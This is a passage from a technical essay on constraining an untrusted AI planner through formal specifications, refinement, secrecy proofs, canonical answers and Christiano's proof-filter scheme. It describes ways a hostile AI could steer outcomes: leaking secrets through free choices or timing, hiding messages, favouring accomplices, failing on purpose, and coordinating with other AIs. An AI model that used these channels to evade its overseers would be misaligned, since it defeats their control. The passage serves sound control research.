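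Suspicion grew because of a different standard. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) describes a random number generator based on elliptic curves that NIST and the NSA released in 2005–2006. After leaked classified documents pointed to the generator, NIST took the unprecedented step of warning people not to use it.

According to the best-known story about the seeds, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made them by hashing a joke such as "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgot the exact words. In 2023, Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could recover the phrases. A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026 with a different answer.

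Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator. Somebody started it with the current time, took 20 bytes at a time as a seed, and rejected seeds that didn't lead to a valid curve. Valsorda wrote a new version of the program and obtained the same seeds. The seed for P-256, a very widely used curve, comes from a run that started on August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 UTC.

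The program doesn't explain every choice. Nobody knows why about half of the valid seeds never appeared in a standard. The seed for P-256 was the second valid one in its run, and the seed for P-224 was the fourth.

Valsorda therefore makes a generous estimate of the NSA's freedom. Suppose it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 valid curves:

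$$\log_2(63{,}072{,}000 \times 16) \approx 29.9 \text{ bits}$$

In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves using 70 bits of freedom. With 30 bits, the chance of finding a curve in a class that rare is about one in a trillion, so Valsorda considers this scenario completely ruled out.

The limited freedom excludes rarer flaws, but thirty bits would still have been enough to find a flaw that affects one curve in a billion. To argue that such common flaws are unlikely, Valsorda relies on the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who think that researchers would have discovered a large class of weak curves during decades of public study.

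The argument from scrutiny has since weakened. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reports that the NSA has announced recent discoveries that affect the security of elliptic-curve cryptography. Wang suspects that the agency had known for years about an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, including Bernstein's Curve25519. This is speculation, but it illustrates a limit of counting choices. If every allowed result has a flaw, then $p = 1$, and an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it without influencing the choice.

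Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, notes that doubts about the seeds had eroded trust in widely used encryption. Planners will cause the same problem if they make choices that people can neither explain nor rule out as hostile, even if nobody has abused that freedom.

### Does any useful specification prevent subversion?

Chlipala is more optimistic about what a specification can exclude. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, he considers attacks that trick a program into running the attacker's code. Engineers know many kinds of these attacks, and attackers keep inventing new ones, but he argues that a specification doesn't have to mention any of them.

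Suppose a proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input, and suppose the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could cause the forbidden behaviour, which would contradict the proof. So no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. The specification could require the correct sum for every request, or only that every output be positive. Meeting either version is enough to prevent a takeover, because an attacker who could run any code could make the service return zero, which both versions forbid.

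The argument is about outsiders who attack a finished program. A planner is in a different position because it decides what the program does in the first place. This service satisfies the weaker specification:

```lean
def service (choose : Nat → Nat) (request : Nat) : Nat :=
  choose request + 1

theorem always_positive (choose : Nat → Nat) (request : Nat) :
    0 < service choose request := by
  unfold service
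  omega
```

The proof works for every function `choose`, so whoever writes the service can pick any positive answer to any request. The answers don't have to be sums. If they are signed 32-bit numbers, the difference between the two specifications is easy to measure:

| Specification | Allowed answers to a request | Writer's freedom per answer | Can an outsider take full control? |
|---|---|---|---|
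| None | $2^{32}$ | 32 bits | Possibly |
| The answer is positive | $2^{31}-1$ | just under 31 bits | No |
| The answer is the correct sum | 1 | 0 bits | No |

The weaker specification prevents a takeover but removes only about one bit of the writer's freedom per answer. A hostile writer could make `choose` treat each request as a small program, run it for a limited time, and return its result. Outsiders could then run their own calculations on the service, although the added 1 would stop them from making it return zero. Chlipala's argument rules out only attacks that give full control over the output.

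Chlipala extends the argument to other attacks, such as overwriting a program's stored data or interfering with its sensors. In each case, either the data didn't matter to the specification, or the attacker could use them to violate it. But data that don't matter to the specification may still matter to people. He mentions an online shopping agent whose specification might be as weak as "never exceed the credit limit". That rules out a bug that keeps repeating the last order, because repeating a huge order could exceed the limit, but it still allows an agent that always buys from a seller its designer favours.

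A dialogue by Yudkowsky in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is more pessimistic. Alice proposes increasingly restricted AI systems, and Bob explains why each is either unsafe or useless. She first suggests an AI that only answers questions, then one in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then one whose answers are just a few bits long. Bob still objects that even a choice between two policies could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

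Alice finally proposes an AI that must prove theorems people chose in advance, using the axioms of standard set theory. A verifier checks each proof and outputs only whether it is valid. Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless, because he and his colleagues rarely know exactly which theorem they need. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, for example about how to design another AI. Bob objects that this would give the first AI "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the design.

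Even if the verifier reveals only one bit, the AI can choose to withhold a proof. A commenter on *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

The planner has more freedom than Alice's final AI because it proposes the contracts, which are also theorems, and because people receive a finished program rather than a single bit. People still fix the top-level theorem, so Bob's objection applies only to choices that the specification leaves open. For example, the planner can use contracts to determine every answer of a service that only has to return a positive number, but it can't change any answer of a service that has to return the correct sum.

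Both Chlipala and Yudkowsky's Bob are right about their own questions, because they need different things from a specification. A specification has to exclude one behaviour that an attacker could otherwise produce to prevent a takeover, but nearly everything, or at least every difference that people would care about, to prevent steering.

Bob was too pessimistic about the value of theorems that people fix in advance. People often know what they want proved about software, and the AI-written proofs about Signal's code are useful even though people approved the specifications before the search began. Bob's standard is higher, though, because he wants an AI that could help the world survive the arrival of other, more dangerous AI systems, and nobody knows how to write a complete specification for that.

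Chlipala expects people to give superintelligent systems so much latitude to make plans and transform the world that no concise specification could describe what they should do. A specification for those tasks may be much closer to "the answer is positive" than to "the answer is the correct sum".

Chlipala also warns that people sometimes overlook an entire dimension of what they want. His example is that a program shouldn't leak secrets through its timing. A specification that requires the correct sum fixes the answer, but the service can still vary how long it takes to respond.

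## Does a proved decomposition keep secrets?

A service that varies its response time can reveal a secret to anyone with a clock. A program can also reveal one in its ordinary output while fully meeting its specification. Suppose a program has access to a secret bit $h$, and the specification says only that the output $v$ must be 0 or 1. Then

$$v : [\,true,\; v \in \{0, 1\}\,] \;\sqsubseteq\; v := h$$

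The refinement law for assignments requires a proof that $h$ is 0 or 1, which is true of any bit. The program is correct, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret. Morgan calls this the refinement paradox in *The Shadow Knows* (2007). *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the problem to a 1989 paper by Jacob.

The sorting plan has the same gap. Suppose each customer record includes a credit rating, and the company sorts the records by postcode, removes the ratings and publishes the list. `Spec` allows records with equal keys in any order, so the merge worker can put customers with bad ratings first within each postcode. The composition proof still holds, but the published order reveals information about the ratings. This leak uses the same kind of free choice that could carry a planner's messages.

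A worker can also hide a secret in how it stores data. If a sequence represents a set, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both stand for {1, 2}, so the order can hold one bit that isn't in the specification. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) gives an example of this in Coq, where a malicious developer uses the choice of representation to store information and change later results.

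### Why refinement loses secrets

The one-bit specification allows four runs, and the program that outputs the secret can produce only two of them:

| Secret | Output | Does the specification allow it? | Can the program produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The specification allows every run that the program can produce, which is all that refinement requires. Under the specification, all four runs are possible, so an observer who sees an output of 1 can't tell what the secret is. The program can't produce the runs in the two middle rows, so an observer who sees a 1 knows that the secret is 1. The leak comes from the absence of those runs and can't be found in any single run, since a secret of 1 and an output of 1 could match by coincidence.

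*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this distinction precise. It describes a system as the set $T$ of all its possible runs. An ordinary property, such as "the output is in order", is also a set of runs, $P$, and the system satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$. Removing runs from $T$ can't then make the system violate $P$, because every subset of $T$ is also a subset of $P$.

A hyperproperty is a set of systems, $\mathbf{H}$, and a system $T$ satisfies it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. Whether a run is acceptable can then depend on which other runs are possible, so removing runs can take a system out of $\mathbf{H}$.

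The best-known secrecy requirement, noninterference, is a hyperproperty. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for deterministic systems. If someone deleted from a run all the commands of users who have access to secrets, the other users would have to see exactly what they saw before. Clarkson and Schneider discuss two versions for systems that can make free choices. In simplified form, with $sec(t)$ for the secret inputs in run $t$ and $pub(t)$ for everything an outsider sees, they are:

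$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{generalized noninterference:}\quad & \forall t_1, t_2 \in T\;\; \exists t_3 \in T:\;\; sec(t_3) = sec(t_1) \,\land\, pub(t_3) = pub(t_2)\\
\text{observational determinism:}\quad & \forall t_1, t_2 \in T:\;\; \text{if } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ look alike at the start, } pub(t_1) = pub(t_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Generalized noninterference requires that anything an outsider sees be compatible with every possible secret. The one-bit specification satisfies this requirement because every combination of secret and output can occur. The program that outputs the secret refines that specification but violates the requirement, so refinement does not preserve generalized noninterference.

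Refinement does preserve observational determinism, which forbids certain pairs of runs, because removing runs can't create a forbidden pair. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of a satisfying system's runs also satisfies it. This is true of every hyperproperty whose violation can be demonstrated by a finite set of partial runs.

Refinement can break other requirements for the same reason. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. A worker who removes the fast runs can push the mean above one second, although the specification allowed every run that remains.

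### Leaving no visible choice

*CSP and determinism in security modelling* (Roscoe, 1995) argues that a system should look deterministic to outsiders, whatever the users with access to secrets do. This leaves no visible choice that could depend on a secret. *Extending noninterference properties to the timed world* (Huang and Roscoe, 2006) shows that if a system satisfies a condition of this kind, so does every refinement of it, and that the condition still holds when two systems that satisfy it run in parallel. Both results are useful for a planner, which has to refine its subtasks and combine them.

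The condition also rejects many secure systems. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss reveals nothing about a secret. But a specification that requires only that the output be 0 or 1 also allows a program that outputs a secret bit, so the condition has to reject both programs.

Requiring a secrecy condition to hold for all refinements can also reject a plan that no real workers could abuse. Suppose one worker holds the secret, and another, who has no access to it, chooses the output. The output can't depend on the secret, however the two do their work. But if the pair is described as a single system, that description has a refinement that outputs the secret, so the condition fails. *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* (Oxford University Computing Laboratory, 2008) discusses such false alarms.

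### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan changes the definition of refinement instead. Besides the visible variable $v$ and the hidden variable $h$, he keeps track of a "shadow" $H$, the set of values that $h$ might have as far as an observer can tell. If $h$ starts as an unknown number from 0 to 3, the shadow changes as follows:

| Step | What the observer learns | Shadow afterwards |
|---|---|---|
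| $v := 0$ | nothing | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| $v := h \bmod 2$ | whether $h$ is odd or even | {1, 3} or {0, 2} |
| $v := h$ | the value of $h$ | only that value |

A refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. The one-bit specification leaves the shadow at {0, 1}, while the program $v := h$ shrinks it to a single value, so the program no longer counts as a refinement.

Some familiar refinements of programs with hidden variables therefore become invalid. Those that involve only visible variables remain valid, which spares people from searching the whole program for secrets each time they change a part of it. But keeping them forces people to assume a more powerful observer. Consider a program that copies the secret into $v$, immediately overwrites it with 0, and then sets $v$ to any value in its range $R$:

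$$
\begin{aligned}
v := h;\; v := 0;\; v :\in R \quad &= \quad v := h;\; v :\in R\\
&\sqsubseteq \quad v := h
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line drops the 0 because the last step overwrites it. The second holds because a step that may set $v$ to anything may also leave it unchanged. Both are ordinary refinements, and the result reveals $h$. The original program must therefore count as revealing $h$ too, which means assuming that the observer sees every value $v$ ever had. Morgan shows by a similar argument that the observer must also see which branch of a program ran.

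Splitting a task can itself leak information. If $h$ is an unknown bit, a single step that sets $v$ to either $h$ or $1-h$ reveals nothing about $h$. But a plan that chooses between two separate steps, $v := h$ and $v := 1-h$, reveals $h$, because the observer sees which step ran.

Morgan uses the method to develop a small but real cryptographic protocol, Rivest's oblivious transfer. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) builds the shadow into a framework for the proof assistant Isabelle and derives conditions for secure refinement there. Changes of data representation are harder to handle. *On compositional information flow aware refinement* explains that if refinements may change the representation freely, refining each of two steps securely no longer guarantees that their sequence is refined securely. The paper addresses this by giving each step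 preconditions and postconditions that relate two runs.

### Contracts about pairs of runs

A composition proof protects a secret only if people put secrecy into the top-level specification. For the sorting task, write $pub(l)$ for the part of a list that the company will publish. The requirement is that for all lists $l_1$ and $l_2$,

$$pub(l_1) = pub(l_2) \;\Rightarrow\; pub(sort(l_1)) = pub(sort(l_2))$$

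If two lists differ only in their credit ratings, the published results must be identical. A sort whose merge step reads the ratings fails this test.

The planner can divide this requirement among the workers, provided each contract also compares two runs. This theorem covers two steps in sequence, where `likeA x y` means that `x` and `y` look alike to an outsider:

```lean
theorem both_discreet {A B C : Type}
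    (likeA : A → A → Prop) (likeB : B → B → Prop)
    (likeC : C → C → Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C)
    (hf : ∀ x y, likeA x y → likeB (f x) (f y))
    (hg : ∀ x y, likeB x y → likeC (g x) (g y)) :
    ∀ x y, likeA x y → likeC (g (f x)) (g (f y)) :=
  fun x y h => hg (f x) (f y) (hf x y h)
```

Halving, sorting and merging each need a clause like `hf`. The original contracts don't cover pairs of runs, so they can't be used to prove secrecy, however carefully the workers meet them.

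To check such a clause with ordinary tools, an engineer can run two copies of the program side by side, as SLED-IFV does for computer chips. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if some fixed number $k$ of runs is always enough to demonstrate a violation, the hyperproperty becomes an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies. Checking the copies together requires a larger search. This result does not cover generalized noninterference, because that condition requires a further run to exist. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend the method to a larger class, which includes all the security conditions of this kind that they have seen.

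Workers that run at the same time need more care. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, points out that requirements like generalized noninterference fall outside the safety–liveness classification, so Abadi and Lamport's composition principle doesn't apply to them. Methods for sequential programs can also miss leaks, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example where the leak is through a counter.

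Even a proof about pairs of runs doesn't protect a secret that the planner already has. If the secret is a bit with value 1, the planner can deliver a program that always outputs 1. This program satisfies noninterference because its output doesn't depend on its secret input, but an accomplice who knows that the output matches the bit still learns the secret. People therefore have to keep the real data from the planner and the workers until the program is finished.

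### What the seL4 proof required

The largest of these proofs concerns seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). It can divide a computer into partitions and restrict which partitions may send information to which others. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues prove in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce these restrictions, even if all the programs running on it after setup are malicious and collude. Roughly, if two states of the system differ only in things that a partition isn't allowed to learn, that partition can't tell them apart after any number of steps.

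An earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code refines an abstract specification. Murray and colleagues wanted to prove secrecy for the much simpler specification and let refinement carry the result down to the code. For this they needed a form of noninterference that survives refinement. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, supply one and show what it demands. If a step from state $s$ can lead to either $s'$ or $s''$, the two must look the same to every partition $d$:

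$$s \to s' \;\text{ and }\; s \to s'' \quad\Rightarrow\quad s' \sim_d s''$$

The original specification didn't meet this condition. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, list three main places where it left a choice open:

- which thread (a running program or part of one) the kernel runs next;
- the order in which the kernel deletes access rights when a program revokes them;
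- the order in which the kernel allocates hardware identifiers for address spaces.

The first shows the danger most clearly. The specification let the kernel run any ready thread, or none. Every sensible scheduler refines this specification, but so does a malicious one that uses a secret in one partition to decide when another may run. The same freedom had been useful in an earlier proof that programs can change only what they have the right to change, because that result held for every scheduler.

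The researchers scheduled the partitions in a fixed rotation with fixed time slices. For the other two choices, Matichuk and Murray describe replacing the free selection with a deterministic one, based on extra data tracked in the specification. Choices that the kernel never exposes to programs could stay open, including some about the hardware identifiers.

The whole effort took about 51 person-months. Making the specification more deterministic took 23 of them, almost as many as the 26 for the secrecy proofs, and the new scheduler took the other two. Murray and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken much longer, more than 25 person-years.

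The proof also uncovered possible leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears. By deleting its own right, a partition could find out whether another partition still had one. The researchers dealt with this by assuming that, for every right that crosses a partition boundary, whoever sets up the system stores a spare copy where no program can reach it. They also assume that all interrupts except the timer's are off, and that devices can't access memory directly. These are environment assumptions, so people have to make sure they hold on each machine.

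### Secrets that leak through time

The seL4 proof establishes little about timing because its model of the machine has no explicit clock, and partitions in the model can observe only the timer's coarse ticks. Murray and colleagues name several leaks that remain. A partition can delay the next one by requesting a kernel operation just before its own time slice ends. Partitions also share caches, which are small, fast memories, so one partition's activity can affect how quickly another reads its data.

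The kernel could refuse requests near the end of a time slice, and it could clear the caches whenever it switches partitions. Such measures reduce performance, and the right balance between speed and secrecy depends on how people use the system. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing leaks on modern commodity hardware, and that the realistic aim is to reduce how much information leaks.

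A model can include time by treating each tick of a clock as something that outsiders see. Huang and Roscoe found that the older test for determinism then needs to change, because it considers only users who perform a secret action at once or never. In one of their examples, a public event follows the secret action only if the user first waits for at least one tick, so the older test passes a system that leaks. Their new test covers users who wait. The later *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP* (Roscoe and Huang, 2013) deals with continuous time, where many systems have no deterministic refinement. It therefore has to replace determinism with the requirement that what outsiders see can't be refined any further.

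For the sorting task, the condition on $pub$ compares only the published lists, so a sorter could return the right list but take longer whenever a customer has a bad rating. People can rule this out by adding the number of steps to what the outsider sees, so that two lists that look alike must also take the same number of steps to sort. A step can still take longer when the processor has to fetch data from main memory instead of a cache, and a proof that only counts steps does not account for that difference.

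## How can the planner's remaining freedom be reduced?

The seL4 researchers prevented leaks by replacing free choices in their specification with fixed ones. The same method works against steering, because the planner can't choose among results if the specification allows only one.

### Allowing only one result

The sort of 1,000 customers by postcode left 2,179 bits of freedom because customers with the same postcode could appear in any order. A stable sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, and this specification requires one:

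```lean
def StableSpec (input output : List Record) : Prop :=
  Ordered output ∧
    ∀ k, output.filter (fun r => r.key == k) =
         input.filter (fun r => r.key == k)
```

`filter` picks out the records with key `k` without changing their order. The new clause makes the permutation clause unnecessary, because it implies that every record appears as many times as before. The only output that satisfies the specification lists the records with the smallest key first, in their original order, then those with the next key, and so on. The planner's freedom over the list therefore falls from 2,179 bits to zero. *A bargain for mergesorts* (Cohen and Sakaguchi, 2024) gives a machine-checked proof that any two stable sorting functions return the same list.

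The subtask contracts have to become stricter too. Write $x|_k$ for the records in $x$ with key $k$, in order. Sorting and merging must now preserve the order of equal keys, and the two parts of the list must give back the original when joined. Then, for every key,

$$r|_k = c|_k \cdot d|_k = a|_k \cdot b|_k = l|_k$$

by the contracts for merging, sorting and halving in turn.

Stricter contracts take more work to prove, and most machine-checked studies of sorting leave stability out. Cohen and Sakaguchi found a way to prove stability with less work. If every merge in a stable mergesort is replaced with concatenation, the program returns its input unchanged. From this property, and from the program's handling its lists only through a few basic operations, they derive order, permutation and stability for many versions of mergesort at once.

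Those versions return the same list but run differently. The kind in OCaml's standard library handles long lists. The kind in Haskell's can produce the first few records without finishing the sort, but it crashes on long lists in languages that evaluate everything immediately. Both meet `StableSpec`, so a planner could still deliver the kind that crashes. People can add time and memory limits to the specification. If they need only one sorted list, they can instead run the program once in isolation, keep the list and delete the program.

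A stable sort also lets whoever arranged the input decide the order of ties. If the planner compiled the customer list in an earlier subtask, it can put its favourites first, and the sort will keep them ahead of any customers they tie with. The company can prevent this by shuffling the list with its own random number generator before sorting.

### Making the planner prove that its answer is canonical

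People can narrow any specification to a single result by putting the possible results in order and asking for the first one that satisfies it. Such a result is called canonical. The proof that there is at most one takes a line:

```lean
theorem canonical_unique {R : Type}
    (Spec : R → Prop) (le : R → R → Prop)
    (antisymm : ∀ a b, le a b → le b a → a = b) (y z : R)
    (hy : Spec y ∧ ∀ w, Spec w → le y w)
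    (hz : Spec z ∧ ∀ w, Spec w → le z w) : y = z :=
  antisymm y z (hy.2 z hz.1) (hz.2 y hy.1)
```

Establishing `hy` for a particular result `y` is the hard part, because it requires showing that no earlier result in the order meets the specification.

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study how an untrusted prover can convince a verifier of this by exchanging messages with it. The verifier is a program with limited time that can flip coins. For every problem $x$ that has a solution, one solution $s(x)$ is canonical, and two conditions must hold:

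$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{for some prover:}\quad & \Pr[\text{the verifier outputs } s(x)] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\\
\text{for every prover:}\quad & \Pr[\text{the verifier outputs } s(x) \text{ or rejects}] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}
\end{aligned}
$$

If $x$ has no solution, the verifier must reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol makes the probability of error as small as desired. A hostile prover can then make the verifier give up, but it has almost no chance of getting a different solution accepted.

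Their main example concerns graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and lines that join some of them. An isomorphism matches the vertices of one graph with those of another so that the lines correspond. Two graphs may have many isomorphisms between them. If ten vertices are interchangeable, there are at least $10!$, which is the number of ways to arrange ten customers from one postcode in a list. The canonical isomorphism matches the first vertex with the lowest-numbered vertex possible, then does the same for the second, and so on.

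Take a graph in which $v_2$ is joined to $v_1$ and $v_3$, and another in which $u_3$ is joined to $u_1$ and $u_2$. The middle vertices have to match, so there are two isomorphisms. The canonical one sends $v_1, v_2, v_3$ to $u_1, u_3, u_2$. Suppose a hostile prover submits the other, which sends $v_1$ to $u_2$. It then has to show that $v_1$ can't go to $u_1$, and the verifier tests this claim:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the graphs.
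2. If it picked the first graph, it puts $v_1$ in position 1 and the other two vertices in positions 2 and 3 at random. If it picked the second, it does the same with $u_1$ in position 1.
3. It sends the prover the rearranged graph, labelled only with positions.
4. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

In both cases, position 1 is at one end, and the middle vertex is equally likely to be in position 2 or 3. The prover can only guess, so its chance of passing 20 such tests is less than one in a million.

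An honest prover submits the canonical isomorphism. The vertex $v_1$ already goes to the lowest number, so the prover only has to show that $v_2$ can't go to $u_2$ once $v_1$ goes to $u_1$. The verifier now fixes two positions, for $v_1$ and $v_2$ or for $u_1$ and $u_2$. The middle vertex is in position 2 for the first graph and position 3 for the second, so the prover always answers correctly.

For larger graphs, the verifier tests every vertex and every lower-numbered alternative in parallel, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the graph. But the coin flips have to stay secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every test.

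### Which problems have canonical proofs

The method also covers problems that a program with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly, such as finding a route through a network of one-way streets. The canonical route is the shortest one, with ties broken alphabetically.

Canonical proofs with a fixed number of rounds probably don't exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if even one of these problems had such a proof, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of ever larger complexity classes, would collapse to its third level, which they consider unlikely. This limit matters for planners because searching for a mathematical proof of limited length is NP-complete. If the number of rounds can grow with the problem, every NP-complete problem has a canonical proof, but the prover may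 need an enormous amount of computing power.

For some easier problems, the prover needs little more time than it takes to find any solution. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, give these approximate running times:

| Problem | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Find three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to 0 | $n^2$ | $n^{1.5}$ |
| Find a set that overlaps every set in another collection (total size $m$) | $m^2$ | $m$ |
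| Find a triangle with total weight 0 among $n$ vertices | $n^3$ | $n^{2+\omega/3}$ |
| Find two perpendicular vectors among $n$ of length $d$ | $n^2d^2$ | $nd$ |
| Find $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another | $n^k$ | $n^{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 2}$ |

Here $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is below 3. For a list of a million numbers, the verifier in the first row takes about a billion steps instead of a trillion. In every row, the proof works because the prover can show quickly that no earlier solution exists.

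Goemans and colleagues also cover linear programming, which people use to divide up resources. Suppose a planner has to share at most ten hours of work between two equally good workers, so it maximises $x + y$ subject to $x + y \le 10$, with neither number negative. Every full division is optimal, and a hostile planner could favour an accomplice. The canonical answer is the one with the largest $x$, which is $x = 10$ and $y = 0$. To prove it, the planner gives $x$ a tiny bonus $\varepsilon$:

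$$(1+\varepsilon)x + y \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)(x+y) \;\le\; 10(1+\varepsilon)$$

Both sides are equal only when $y = 0$ and $x = 10$, so this is the only optimum of the altered problem. Goemans and colleagues use this idea for linear programs in general.

A canonical answer can also be arbitrary. In this example, the first worker gets all the hours, although the company might have preferred an even split. If the planner decides which worker comes first, it still decides who gets the hours.

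Both papers suggest canonical proofs as a defence against the sort of sabotage that people feared in the elliptic-curve standards. An authority that chose the numbers for a cryptographic system would have to prove that they were the canonical ones, so nobody could suspect it of picking numbers with a secret weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this is feasible for two standard ingredients, large primes and primitive roots. Somebody also has to choose the rule that defines which numbers are canonical. Even "take the smallest suitable coefficient" had many defensible versions, so people must fix the rule before the planner starts, and without its advice.

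Requiring a canonical answer can make a problem much harder when there is no prover to help. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) cites the example of finding a 1 in a long string of bits that contains many 1s. Checking a few random positions is enough to find one, but a method that returns the same position every time has to check about $\sqrt{N}$ of the $N$ bits (about a million for a trillion bits), even on a quantum computer.

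### Asking only yes-or-no questions

When people can't prove that an answer is canonical, they might try to give the AI an incentive to produce the canonical one. Christiano proposed such a scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. An AI gives its proof of a theorem to a filter, which checks the proof and tells people only whether it was valid. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't send a message through the timing of the report. People use a new AI for each question. If the filter reports success, they give that AI what it wants most, and otherwise they destroy it.

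They first ask the AIs for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until one AI succeeds. Then they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and fix the remaining symbols one at a time in the same way. Suppose the only valid proofs of a theorem are 010 and 101. The AIs fail at lengths 1 and 2, and one succeeds at length 3. The next AI finds a proof that begins with 0, and further questions lead to 010. No AI picked this proof, which is the first in alphabetical order of the shortest proofs that the AIs can find.

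The scheme needs up to two questions for each bit of the proof, which is far too many for a long one. A variant uses random constraints that each rule out half of all possible proofs, such as requiring a randomly chosen set of the proof's bits to contain an even number of 1s. If $N$ proofs are valid, about $N/2^k$ of them satisfy $k$ constraints. People search for the value of $k$ that leaves a single proof, then let the last AI send it in full. For a proof with a trillion bits, finding the length takes about 40 questions and finding $k$ takes another 40. The result is a random valid proof instead of the first one. Christiano notes that even a random solution is dangerous if most solutions are, for example if nearly every cure for cancer also killed everyone.

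The weakness of both versions is that an AI can fail on purpose. The filter ensures that every "yes" is true, but no check confirms that a "no" is true. In the example, suppose 101 contains a hidden threat. If the AI that should have found a proof beginning with 0 sacrifices itself by submitting nothing, the remaining questions lead to 101, and the scheme delivers the proof it was supposed to avoid.

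Christiano argued that no AI would do this if it cared more about its own reward than about anything that happened later. Commenters replied that the AIs might coordinate without communicating. Each could work out that the others reason the same way, and all could settle on an obvious target, such as the first proof that contains a harmful message. In a follow-up post, *motivating optimization processes*, Christiano considered an AI that cares only about the next month and can release a second, dangerous AI. If both make decisions the same way, the first might treat the choice as a joint one and accept a small loss so that the second gains a lot. Christiano didn't know how to rule this out. He later added a note to the original post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

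A pseudo-deterministic proof avoids this problem because the prover must also prove each "no", which makes the proof much harder to obtain.

### Removing what the proof doesn't use

A planner can also steer the result by adding requirements that aren't in the specification, such as a clause in the merge contract that puts certain customers first. The proof of `extra_ok` used only `h.1`, the part about the specification, so people could delete the extra clause and the proof would still work.

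Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016) automate this kind of search in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*. In their example, a system combines each input with its previous output in some way, takes the absolute value, and adds it to a running total. The total is never negative, however the system combines the numbers, so the tool reports that the proof doesn't depend on the combining step. An ordinary analysis of which values feed into which would have kept that step.

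The simplest way to find the parts a proof needs is to remove one part at a time and try to prove the property again. A faster method extracts from the solver the parts it used. On 476 models, the fast method added an average of 17% to the proof time with the best of four solvers. The sets it found were on average 21% larger than necessary, and in the worst case about eight times as large. Removing every unnecessary part took more than 30 times as long as the proof alone. In many settings, no algorithm can always tell whether a set is minimal. A tool for compositional proofs now includes the fast method and uses it to trace which low-level requirements support each high-level one.

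Research on automated planning, where a plan is a sequence of actions, has found similar limits. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls a plan perfectly justified if removing any group of its actions would break it. According to *ACPBench* (2024), deciding whether a plan needs all its actions is NP-hard in general, although testing single actions or consecutive pairs is easy. Testing single actions isn't enough, because a plan might needlessly unlock a door and later lock it again. Removing either action alone may break the plan, but removing both doesn't.

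A hostile planner can make its additions look necessary. It can write a composition proof that uses the extra clause needlessly, so people should look for a new proof without the clause instead of relying on the planner's. It can also make the plan depend on a by-product, such as the customer database, and then no test of this kind would remove the by-product.

Deletion has drawbacks. If two subtasks are each sufficient without the other, somebody has to choose which one to delete. Sometimes people want both, so that one can serve as a backup if the other fails. Deleting a clause also gives workers back the freedom that the clause removed, and a worker might be the planner's accomplice. Only a stricter specification, such as `StableSpec`, takes that freedom from both the planner and the workers.

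### Choosing among several proved plans

People can ask several planners for plans, check all the composition proofs, and choose at random among the plans whose proofs pass. If $h$ of $m$ planners are hostile and each planner enters one plan that passes, a hostile plan wins with probability $h/m$. A hostile planner that wins has as much freedom as before, so the lottery makes steering less likely but no less harmful. The organisers also have to make sure that no planner enters twice under different names.

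If people choose instead, they can reject a plan that looks bad and pick the cheapest or the fastest. But a hostile planner can make its plan look attractive, which may raise the chance that it is chosen well above $1/m$. A plan's appeal has no effect on a lottery, but a lottery is as likely to pick the worst plan as the best.

Competition works better against a planner that pretends to fail. A planner might claim that it can find a plan only for the weak security system. One honest planner with a proved plan for another design refutes part of that claim, and nobody has to trust either planner.

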